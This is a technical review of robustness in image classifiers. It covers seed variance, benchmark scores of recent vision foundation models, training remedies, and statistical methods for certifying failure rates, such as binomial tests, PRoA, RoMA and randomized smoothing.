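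*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results for eight seeds of ResNet-18 trained with its method for improving robustness to corruption. Clean accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 68.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. Three of the eight models had the same clean accuracy, 68.5%, but scored 34.2%, 35.3% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C. The ordinary ResNet-18 was more accurate than all eight on clean images (69.2%) and less accurate on ImageNet-C (32.9%). The method improved ImageNet-C accuracy by 2.5 points on average, less than the 3.4-point gap between its most and least robust seeds.

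*Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) found that models can match each other on clean ImageNet images and still behave differently on other tests, even when they come from a single training run rather than separate runs with different seeds.

The largest spread comes from Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, each with a different seed. For 100 test images per network, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel could alter the prediction. Certified robustness is the share of images with such a proof. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, it averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 points, about 500 times smaller.

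That comparison exaggerates the contrast for three reasons. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some of the spread may reflect how easy a network is to verify rather than how robust it is. Finally, certified robustness falls steeply near this $\epsilon$, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a 29-point gap corresponds to a difference in $\epsilon$ of only about 0.001. The networks therefore still differed in the size of change they could provably withstand, but by roughly 14%.

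Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves to check whether the networks that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.966 between the halves. On a second data set, pictures of the surface of Mars with and without frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. The spread in certified robustness was also smaller there, about 5 to 6 points at most values of $\epsilon$. Testing only 100 images could account for much of that spread, since the sampling error of a single score is up to five points.

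On the care label, AlexNet got a B with a Corr score of 1.00 and ResNet-18 got a C with 1.02, a difference that may well be due to chance. The eight ResNet-18 models in *Suppress and Diversify* had a standard deviation of about one point on ImageNet-C. Given AlexNet's error rates, one point of extra error on every corruption adds about 0.03 to a Corr score. If ordinary ResNet-18 models vary as much as those eight, another training run could easily have reversed the two grades.

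A buyer who downloads a particular file of weights doesn't have to worry about other seeds, because the test results describe that file. Seeds matter when a developer retrains the model or a buyer relies on published scores for another copy of the same network, which is another reason for a certificate to name the exact weights. Claims that one type of network is more robust than another require several training runs of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point for medical imaging, using simulations to show how variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to call one model better.

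### When accuracy and robustness rise together

There is also good evidence that accurate models tend to be robust. The six ordinary networks in the wavelet experiment rank in the same order by accuracy and by noise mCE, except that VGG16bn and ResNet34 trade places. Kalita and Singh compared 13 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between clean accuracy and performance on corrupted images. Hesse and colleagues studied 326 ImageNet models and found that training on a larger data set improved both accuracy and corruption robustness. They measured robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy, so the improvement means that accuracy on corrupted images rose proportionally more than clean accuracy.

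This evidence fits with the counterexamples once the range of models is taken into account. Suppose each model's accuracy on corrupted images is its clean accuracy, minus a constant, plus a deviation of its own. If the clean accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and the deviations are independent with standard deviation $\sigma_d$, the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_d^2}}.$$

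With deviations of 3 points, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.94 across a wide range of models ($\sigma_a = 8$) but 0.16 among models of similar accuracy ($\sigma_a = 0.5$). Accuracy is a good way to rule out a weak model such as AlexNet, but a buyer choosing among models whose accuracies are within a point of each other learns almost nothing from it about their robustness.

The relationship is strongest for common corruptions, when researchers measure accuracy on the corrupted images. It largely disappears when they measure the rise in error, shown in the Corr column, which barely improved between AlexNet and ResNet. Kalita and Singh note that earlier studies of other shifts in the data often found a linear relationship too.

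Accuracy and robustness to adversarial perturbations can move in opposite directions. Hesse and colleagues found that larger training sets made transformers more accurate but less robust to attack. Adversarial training makes models more robust but less accurate. Among adversarially trained models, however, accuracy and robustness can rise together, as they did from ResNet-101 to Swin-L in the ARES figures.

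The pattern may not extend to models that answer questions about images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which such models' accuracy correlated only weakly with their robustness.

### Stability or confidence

Since small margins make predictions fragile, a system could look for likely errors in two ways. It could alter each image slightly and check whether the prediction changes, or it could simply read off the model's confidence, the probability it gives its top class. Kalita and Singh compared the two. Their Decision Consistency Framework applies the six mild changes to an image and computes

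$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D),$$

where $S$ is the share of changes that leave the prediction the same and $D$ is the average change in confidence. They judged each method by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Confidence scored highest on clean images. Across four convolutional networks and four data sets, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.819 for consistency and 0.700 for counting flips alone. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as much computation as confidence.

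The flip inequality shows that whether a prediction flips depends on its margin and on how far the scores move. The model's ordinary output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if the scores move by different amounts for right and wrong predictions with the same output. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, the amount of movement separated right from wrong predictions with a score of 0.515, which is close to chance.

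Consistency is more useful when something has distorted the model's confidence. Noise often makes models give wrong answers with high confidence, and on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most informative of the six changes on these corruptions. It removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on it. But a detector that combined consistency with confidence gained almost nothing on noise (0.002) when it was trained only on other kinds of corruption. A buyer would need labeled examples of similar noise to benefit from the combination.

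Attacks distort confidence even more. Kalita and Singh tried to tell clean images from ones attacked using PGD with a limit of 2/255. Consistency scored 0.83, but confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the attack makes the model very sure of the wrong class. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can search for images that also stay stable under the six changes. At 4/255, such an attack lowered the consistency score to 0.09 but changed only 6% of predictions, compared with 98% for plain PGD. Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack, and a better one might avoid this trade-off.

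The inequality also gives a way to identify stable predictions with little computation. The user takes a sample of $n$ images, which need no labels, and records the largest value of $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$ for each image under the six changes. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$-th smallest of these values, where $\beta$ is the accepted risk. For 1,000 images and a risk of 5%, it is the 951st. The system then certifies any new image whose margin exceeds the threshold, without applying the six changes to it. If the new image comes from the same source as the sample, the chance that the system certifies it and one of the six changes flips its prediction is at most $\beta$.

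The bound held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's test runs. With a 5% risk, the rule certified 23% of images on average, and 98.9% of the certified predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The certified share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The rule certified fewer than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so it would be of little use to a buyer whose cameras often produce degraded pictures.

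## How recent models score and what training changes

The published scores of AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large are out of date. Morik and colleagues tested these small networks in 2021, and the results of Hendrycks and Dietterich are from 2019. A buyer who wants high accuracy today would probably start from a vision foundation model and add a small classifier to it.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares several of the strongest foundation models on ImageNet-C. The DINOv3 network has seven billion parameters and, like its predecessor DINOv2, learned from photographs without labels or captions. PEcore, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are successors to CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with their captions. For each model, the researchers left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet.

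| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Average error on ImageNet-C (%) | Rise above clean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 76.1 | 76.7 | 60.5 | 36.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 | 26.0 | 13.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 12.8 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 19.0 | 6.3 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.9 |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying mCE by 78.9%, AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions. For ResNet-50 this gives an average error of 60.5%, close to the 60.8% that Rusak and colleagues measured.

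Corruption raises DINOv3's error by about 4 points and AlexNet's by about 35, so DINOv3's Corr score would be roughly 0.1, compared with the 0.94 that earned MobileNetV3-Large an A. This estimate assumes that the newer models' figures are mCEs, the usual score on this test. If they were plain error rates, DINOv3's Corr score would still be about 0.23. The comparison with 2019 isn't exact, because the newer models received images of 448 or 512 pixels instead of 224.

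Accuracy on clean images is still a poor guide to robustness among models this good. PEcore and SigLIP 2 differ by 0.2 points on clean images and by about 6 points on corrupted ones. DINOv2 is less accurate than SigLIP 2 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones.

The other two columns of the care label are harder to fill in for recent models. Neither *DINOv3* nor the 55-model benchmark in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes ImageNet-P.

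A low mCE does not mean that a model is robust to adversarial attacks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested image encoders on identifying which pictures look alike. Under attack, the scores of ordinary CLIP and DINOv2 encoders fell almost to zero, while adversarially trained versions kept part of their performance.

### Scores on newer tests

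Some of the improvement on ImageNet-C may come from blurred and compressed pictures in the training data. The six distortions in *LAION-C* are much rarer on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of tiny pictures, and another covers it with small patches of other photographs. Models sort the images into 16 broad groups, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

| Model | Clean accuracy, 1,000 classes (%) | LAION-C accuracy, 16 groups (%) |
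|---|---|---|
| EVA-02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, CLIP training | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP training | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ViT-L, CLIP training | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP training | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ViT-B | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 81.2 | 19.9 |

The accuracies of ViT-L and ConvNeXt-B differ by 0.7 points on clean images and by 15.5 points on the new test. Model rankings on the old and new tests agree only moderately. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order.

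The best of 19 human participants scored 55.2% and the average participant 47.0%, so several models did better than people. The models' lead came mainly from distortions that cover the object or change its brightness. At the highest level, the patches hide about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that some models classify these pictures from the remaining background.

The best choice of model can also depend on how strongly the image is changed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increases several kinds of change. With no change, a large ConvNeXt was 93% accurate and a large CLIP transformer 88%. They tied at 86% at the second-highest level, and at the highest the CLIP model led by 83% to 80%. ConvNeXt still had the higher average, so a buyer who expects severe conditions would need to see the accuracy at each level.

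The ranking of vision-language models can depend on whether a metric counts all errors or only those added by altering the image. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) scored such models under 49 kinds of alteration. Qwen models tended to have lower mCE because they started from higher accuracy, while InternVL3.5 did better on a measure of relative degradation.

### Six foundation models under nine perturbations

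Liu and colleagues proposed DivergenceRadius and used it to compare four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models. Their nine "common perturbations" are mostly milder versions of ImageNet-C's corruptions: JPEG compression, brightness and contrast changes, defocus and glass blur, elastic distortion, fog, frost and Gaussian noise. The results are therefore more relevant to Corr than to Pert.

Transformers had more stable embeddings than ResNets. CLIP's ViT-B/16 had a smaller radius than its ResNet-50 under all nine perturbations on all three data sets, and ViT-L/14 likewise had a smaller radius than the ResNet RN50×64. Model size can't explain the second result, since ViT-L/14 has 304 million parameters and RN50×64 has 420 million. However, a smaller radius doesn't always mean fewer errors.

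The effects of size and training were less consistent. Larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. Of two transformers of the same size, the DINOv2 model was more stable under JPEG compression (a radius of 0.038, against 0.084 for CLIP), and the CLIP model was more stable under defocus blur (0.108, against 0.146 for DINOv2).

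Liu and colleagues also measured ImageNet accuracy for one model from each family. CLIP ViT-L/14 was tested zero-shot, meaning it compared each image with the written class names without training on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 ViT-g/14 had a linear classifier trained on those labels.

| Perturbation | CLIP, points lost from 68.4% | DINOv2, points lost from 86.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
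| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

CLIP lost more accuracy than DINOv2 under all nine perturbations, with an average loss of 4.5 points against 1.9. That doesn't show that DINOv2's training method is better, because its model was also nearly four times as large and had a classifier fitted to ImageNet. The average radius is more useful to a buyer, because it requires no labels and predicted which perturbations would reduce accuracy most. Its correlation with accuracy loss across the perturbations was 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2.

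They then tried to make CLIP more robust by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further, on 20,000 ImageNet images. If $e$ is the original embedding, $e'$ the new one and $P(x,k)$ the altered image, the training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \cos\big(e'(x),e'(P(x,k))\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\cos\big(e(x),e'(x)\big).$$

The first term encourages stability, and the second keeps the embeddings of unaltered images in place. With $\lambda=1$, the radius under JPEG compression fell to 0.06 and clean accuracy fell from 68.4% to 68.0%. With $\lambda=5$, the radius was 0.07 and accuracy was 68.3%. The loss in accuracy and the gain in stability are both small, and the gain is for the same kind of compression used in training.

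### What larger models and more data do

Developers can raise robustness scores in several other ways. In the table, "Noise" means accuracy under attack at a fixed epsilon, because the care label's own Noise score is based on too few images to show the effect of training.

| Remedy | Score it mainly improves | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and broader training data | Corr and Pert | Usually rises |
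| Augmentation | Corr, sometimes Pert | Changes little |
| Protecting the early layers during training | Corr | Falls slightly |
| Anti-aliasing | Pert | Changes little |
| Adversarial training | Noise | Usually falls by several points |
| Adaptation at test time | Corr | Can fall on clean images |

Scale was the first remedy to substantially improve corruption and perturbation robustness. The ResNeXt WSL models that Orhan tested in 2019 became more robust after training on about a billion Instagram images. A year later, Google's Noisy Student reached an mCE of 28.3%, a mean flip rate of 12.2% and a clean accuracy of 88.4%. One network predicted labels for 300 million unlabeled photographs, and a larger network then trained on those labels, with noise and augmentation to make the task harder. DINOv3 has the same clean accuracy and an mCE almost nine points lower.

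Within the DINOv2 family, larger models are much more robust to image corruption. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports clean accuracies of 81.2%, 83.4% and 86.3% for the small, base and large models. Their mean corruption errors (mCE) on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, are 54.3%, 42.8% and 31.4%. The large model improves on the small one by about 5 points in clean accuracy and 23 in mCE.

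*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on ImageNet-C and five other kinds of alteration, including drawings and partly transparent geometric masks. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, none of the tests used the model's gradients. The study measured the share of correct predictions that became wrong after each alteration. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in that share, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.4. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion, the full range in the study, is associated with about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in parameters. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so neither figure cleanly isolates cause and effect.

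The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model did best of the 36 models, losing 10.3% of its correct predictions, and SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of DINOv2's training images.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) provides a closer comparison because its models all use the same architecture, ViT-B/16. The researchers fine-tuned them to recognize types of aircraft, then added random noise to the test images.

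| Earlier training | Accuracy without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 96.6 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 94.0 | 85.7 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 91.8 | 77.7 |
| CLIP, 2 billion captioned images from LAION | 89.2 | 67.6 |

ImageNet-21k has about 14 million images, far fewer than either CLIP collection, yet the model trained on it lost only 2 points. The CLIP models may have been at a disadvantage because their input images were scaled with ImageNet's color averages rather than CLIP's. Another CLIP model, tested both ways, lost 12.0 points with ImageNet's averages and 10.2 with CLIP's, a difference too small to explain the gap.

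A small model can also gain robustness by imitating another model. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* describes Proteus, a set of networks trained to imitate DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Its base model had an ImageNet-C score of 38.6%, better than the 42.8% of DINOv2's base model, and was 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. A buyer with limited hardware could therefore get much of the benefit of a model with billions of parameters without running one.

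### Augmentation and the early layers

Data augmentation takes less compute than scaling up and usually leaves clean accuracy about the same. It mainly improves corruption robustness. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, can also improve perturbation robustness because its training penalizes a network for making different predictions on differently altered copies of the same image.

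Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that AugMix and two other training methods made the deeper layers of ResNet-50 more robust to corruption, but not the early layers, which detect simple patterns. In ordinary training, the early layers' responses to clean and corrupted copies of an image were most similar near the start and became less similar as training continued.

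Two training methods limit changes to a network's early layers. The first freezes these layers after the first part of training. The second saves an early copy of them, restores it later and then updates it only slowly. The rest of the network continues to learn as usual. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with the first method and 43.1% with the second. Adding strong augmentation to the second raised it to 46.5%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, both methods lowered the clean accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact network, from 84.6% to 84.2%.

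Changing the architecture can improve perturbation robustness (Pert) more than changing the training images. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applied anti-aliasing to a small transformer. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. An earlier method reached 100% for whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% for half-pixel shifts, compared with 99.4% for the new method. The half-pixel result matters more in deployment because objects in front of a real camera don't move by whole pixels.

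### Adversarial training and human judgment

Adversarial training is the only one of these remedies that reliably raises accuracy under attack, but it also lowers clean accuracy the most. Bunzel compared the 30 ImageNet models in RobustBench with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The robust versions were 8.5 points less accurate on average and 20.5 in the worst case, and only one was more accurate, by 0.4 points. The true loss may be larger, because many of the ordinary versions used training recipes that developers have since improved.

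Adversarial training can also make a model less robust to other kinds of image changes. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that it lowered a given architecture's accuracy on most of their data sets of unusual images, even though it made the network rely more on shape, as people do. A buyer more concerned about fog than attacks could therefore end up with a worse model by choosing the one with the best adversarial score.

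The experiment by Reznik and colleagues gives little support to the idea that adversarially trained models classify images more as people do, even though changes too small for a person to notice fool them less easily. On pictures about which two robust models confidently disagreed, each of the four models tested agreed with people only about half the time. Ambiguity does not explain this, since the models agreed with people 45% to 55% of the time on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same class, and the result was much the same when people felt certain.

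The design of the test did not force this result, because a model that judged the pictures as people do could have scored well. Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers from each model's own predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement between people. Each model then matched 86% to 88% of the simulated answers, even on pictures designed to fool it.

More robust models did not agree with people more closely. When the pictures targeted other models, agreement rose to between 65% and 72%. ResNet-101 did significantly better than Swin-L on these pictures, even though ResNet-101's accuracy under AutoAttack is 20 points lower. Among the 17 other robust models, agreement had no significant relationship with clean accuracy or size either. The study included no models trained without adversarial examples, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped or hurt. Earlier studies found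 that such training brings some aspects of a network's behavior closer to human vision, but a certificate should not present a high adversarial score as evidence of human-like judgment.

### Adaptation at test time

A deployed network can also adjust itself to the images it receives. The simplest method uses batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each internal value and divides by a stored standard deviation. Both come from the training images. Fog or noise shifts the values, so the stored figures no longer fit. The remedy is to estimate them again from the new images, without labels, and blend the two:

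$$\mu=\frac{N\mu_{\text{train}}+n\mu_{\text{new}}}{N+n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of new images and $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics keep. With $N=16$ and $n=48$, the new images get three quarters of the weight in the mean. The variance is weighted the same way. Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that this adaptation lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% without retraining.

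The gain is in Corr and depends on the batch. If a camera sends 48 pictures of the same product, batch normalization may remove the product's own features as if they were a shift, and accuracy can fall even on clean images. The prediction for one picture also depends on the other pictures in its batch, so a certificate would have to specify the batch size and how images are grouped. Most vision transformers don't use batch normalization and would need another method.

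### Whether a gain carries over

*LAION-C* shows how much a score can rise when the training matches the test. To prove that the task was solvable, a large transformer was fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures with the six test distortions. Its average accuracy on the distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images in the same 16 groups fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. This result doesn't show how the model would handle a distortion it wasn't trained on, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on particular corruptions failed to help with new ones.

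Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 models on images, half of them overlaid with colored geometric masks. This made the models more robust to masks with a different structure, but not to masks in new colors. A developer who tested only new structures would have wrongly concluded that the improvement was general.

Yang and colleagues' methods add no distorted images to the training data, so exposure to such images can't explain their gains. The size of the gain still depended on the test. When they froze MobileNetV2's early layers partway through training, its mCE on the 100-class tests fell by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C, 1.0 on ImageNet-3DCC and 0.5 on ImageNet-C̄, which Mintun and colleagues built to differ from ImageNet-C. A buyer comparing two "robust" versions of a model should ask for results on at least one set built to differ from ImageNet-C, or photograph a few hundred labeled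 objects through a dirty lens and test both versions on the photos.

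## From a measured score to a guarantee

A test score describes only the images in the test. A certifier who wants to guarantee anything about other images must decide before testing which changes the guarantee covers, how often the model may fail under them, and what confidence level the result must meet. The care label sets no failure limit or confidence level, and it covers only the changes in ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and its PGD test.

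The right kind of guarantee depends on what causes the change to the image. Fog isn't chosen to make the model fail, so a tester can sample it at random and bound how often the model fails. An attacker picks the worst change, so the certifier needs a proof that covers every change up to some size.

### 299 trials without a failure

Suppose a buyer will accept a model that fails on fewer than 1% of blurred pictures from a particular camera. The tester draws a picture and a blur at random, checks the model's answer, and repeats this with a new picture and a new blur each time. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of 299 trials without a failure would be at most

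$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

A run of 299 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, while 298 trials would fall just short of that confidence level. The 95% describes the reliability of the test, which would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% or more at most one time in 20.

The tester can also allow some failures. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend the exact binomial test. If $k$ of $n$ trials fail and the limit is $\kappa$, the model passes at 95% confidence when

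$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\kappa^i(1-\kappa)^{n-i} \le 0.05.$$

With a limit of 1%, allowing one failure requires 473 trials and allowing two requires 628. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. A tester who sees a failure in the first 299 trials and keeps adding trials until the model passes gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

Mu and Lim warn against using the Agresti–Coull interval, a common approximation, when failures are rare. After 299 trials without a failure, its upper limit is 1.08%, so a model that passes the exact test would fail. Their own example is less convincing. With two failures in 30 trials, the approximation puts the failure rate above 1%, but so does the exact test when used to check for an excess of failures.

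Guaranteeing a lower failure rate takes many more trials, roughly three divided by the rate, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million. The trials must be independent, which neighboring video frames are not. The result applies only to the tested weights, since a retrained copy can behave differently. A 1% limit on errors is far too strict for the models on the care label. ResNet-18 mislabels three in ten unaltered photographs, so it would probably fail within the first few trials.

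Mu and Lim define tower robustness as the chance that a model is correct on a random image after a small random change. This is very close to the corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined in 2019, but with small changes instead of visible corruptions. Mu and Lim derive bounds on tower robustness from separate tests of each image, but the bounds can be wide. If 80% of images pass a test with a 1% failure limit and 95% confidence, tower robustness lies between 71% and 99.8%. Applying one random change to each of 10,000 random images and counting the correct answers would estimate it with a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

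### A failure rate for each image

An average failure rate of 5% could mean that the classifier fails on every image under one change in 20, or that it always fails on 5% of images. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) separates these cases by testing each image individually. It certifies an image if random changes of one kind, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees, make the classifier fail less than 5% of the time.

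Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's two highest class probabilities on the unaltered image. The prediction cannot change unless some probability moves by at least $(p_1-p_2)/2$, so an altered copy passes if every probability moves by less than that. A copy can fail this rule even when the prediction stays the same, for example if the top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 and the remaining probability spreads over many classes.

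PRoA keeps drawing copies until the result is clear. An ordinary confidence bound would not be valid here, because a tester who checks after every batch could stop at a lucky moment. Zhang and colleagues use a wider margin that holds whenever the test stops. For $n$ copies and an error probability of $\delta$, it is

$$\varepsilon(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$

PRoA certifies the image if the share of copies that pass, minus this margin, is at least 95%. It rejects the image if the share plus the margin is below 95%, and stops without a decision if it reaches a preset number of copies first. With $\delta=10^{-10}$, certification takes about 6,900 copies even if none fails, whereas an exact test with a fixed sample would need only 449. But PRoA can reject a very fragile image after fewer than 100 copies.

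The table shows the percentage of 500 random ImageNet images that PRoA certified at this $\delta$, along with each model's clean accuracy.

| Change | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNetV2-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 77.3 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 85.2 |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 43 | 49 | 54 | 41 |
| Shift, up to 30% of the width | 47 | 57 | 57 | 49 |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 44 | 51 | 54 | 43 |
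| Hue | 48 | 57 | 63 | 54 |
| Saturation | 72 | 81 | 86 | 73 |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 62 | 65 | 40 | 34 |
| Gaussian blur | 8 | 17 | 17 | 30 |

ViT-B/16 is the most accurate of the four models. It has the most certified images under blur but the fewest under rotation and under changes in brightness and contrast. MobileNetV2 is certified under blur on only 8% of images, or 6% according to another table in the same paper.

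The blur result depends heavily on the chosen range. The paper sets blur by its variance, which goes up to 9, a standard deviation of 3 pixels. If the draws were spread evenly over that range of variances, a prediction that failed only above 2.9 pixels would fail in $(9-8.41)/9=6.6\%$ of draws, and PRoA would reject the image. A buyer whose camera is only slightly out of focus should rerun the test with a smaller range.

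The very high confidence applies to the verdict on each image. The percentages in the table come from 500 images, so their margins of error are up to about four points. The paper also misdescribes the 57.8% of images that PRoA certified for ResNetV2-50 under rotation at 99.99% confidence. It presents them as the images that fail more than 5% of the time, but they are the ones that fail at most 5% of the time.

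### Fixing the limit before the test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes dividing certification between a public authority and the developer. The authority first sets the tolerated failure rate and the range of changes. The developer then uses sampling to show that the model stays within that rate. Because the rate and range are public, anyone can repeat the test and confirm or overturn the certificate.

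For a model that works in several conditions, they weight each condition by how often it occurs:

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\,P(\text{failure}\mid\text{condition } i).$$

Imagine a camera that sees fog 5% of the time, motion blur 10% of the time and clear scenes otherwise. If the model fails on 2% of foggy pictures, 1% of blurred ones and 0.1% of clear ones, the total is

$$0.05\times2\%+0.10\times1\%+0.85\times0.1\%=0.285\%.$$

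The second stage uses RoMA, which makes random changes to one image and records the highest probability that the model gives to any wrong class. If these probabilities follow a normal distribution, or do so after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often they would cross a threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one class and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. It uses only images that the model already classifies correctly, so the certified failure rate leaves out errors on unchanged images.

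RoMA estimates failure rates too low to observe by extrapolating from the fitted curve, and this extrapolation is also its main weakness. Suppose 100 altered copies give wrong-class probabilities with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a probability of 0.50, six standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 100 often can't distinguish a normal distribution from a logistic one with the same mean and standard deviation, but the estimated failure rate is about one in a billion under the normal distribution and one in 53,000 under the logistic.

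Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. That accuracy is reassuring for a limit of 5%, but it doesn't support the limit in their main example, a hypothetical automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, a figure they take from aviation. The example has no measured results.

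Sample size is another obstacle to such a low limit. To get a margin of $t$ at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires $\ln(100)/(2t^2)$ images. That is about 23,000 images for a margin of one percentage point and $2.3\times10^{18}$ for a margin of one in a billion, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. The exact binomial test needs far fewer, but still requires 4.6 billion independent images without a failure. A rate per image also differs from a rate per hour, since a camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour.

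If the values do not follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes and stating which changes the certificate no longer covers. This is reasonable only if the authority approves the new range. Otherwise a developer could keep narrowing it until the model passed.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against attacks, one image at a time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to apply it to any classifier that copes well with Gaussian noise. It has four steps:

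1. Choose a noise strength $\sigma$ and make many copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise.
2. Classify a small batch of copies, for instance 50, and take the most common class as the prediction.
3. Classify a much larger batch and calculate a lower confidence bound, $p_A$, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, certify a radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

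The batches have to be separate, because a class that won by luck in one batch would look too strong if the same copies also measured its probability. If $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, the radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. All the other classes together have a probability of at most $1-p_A$, so the tester can use that for $p_B$, and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$,

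$$R=0.5\times1.28\approx0.64.$$

No change to the input shorter than 0.64 can alter the prediction. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

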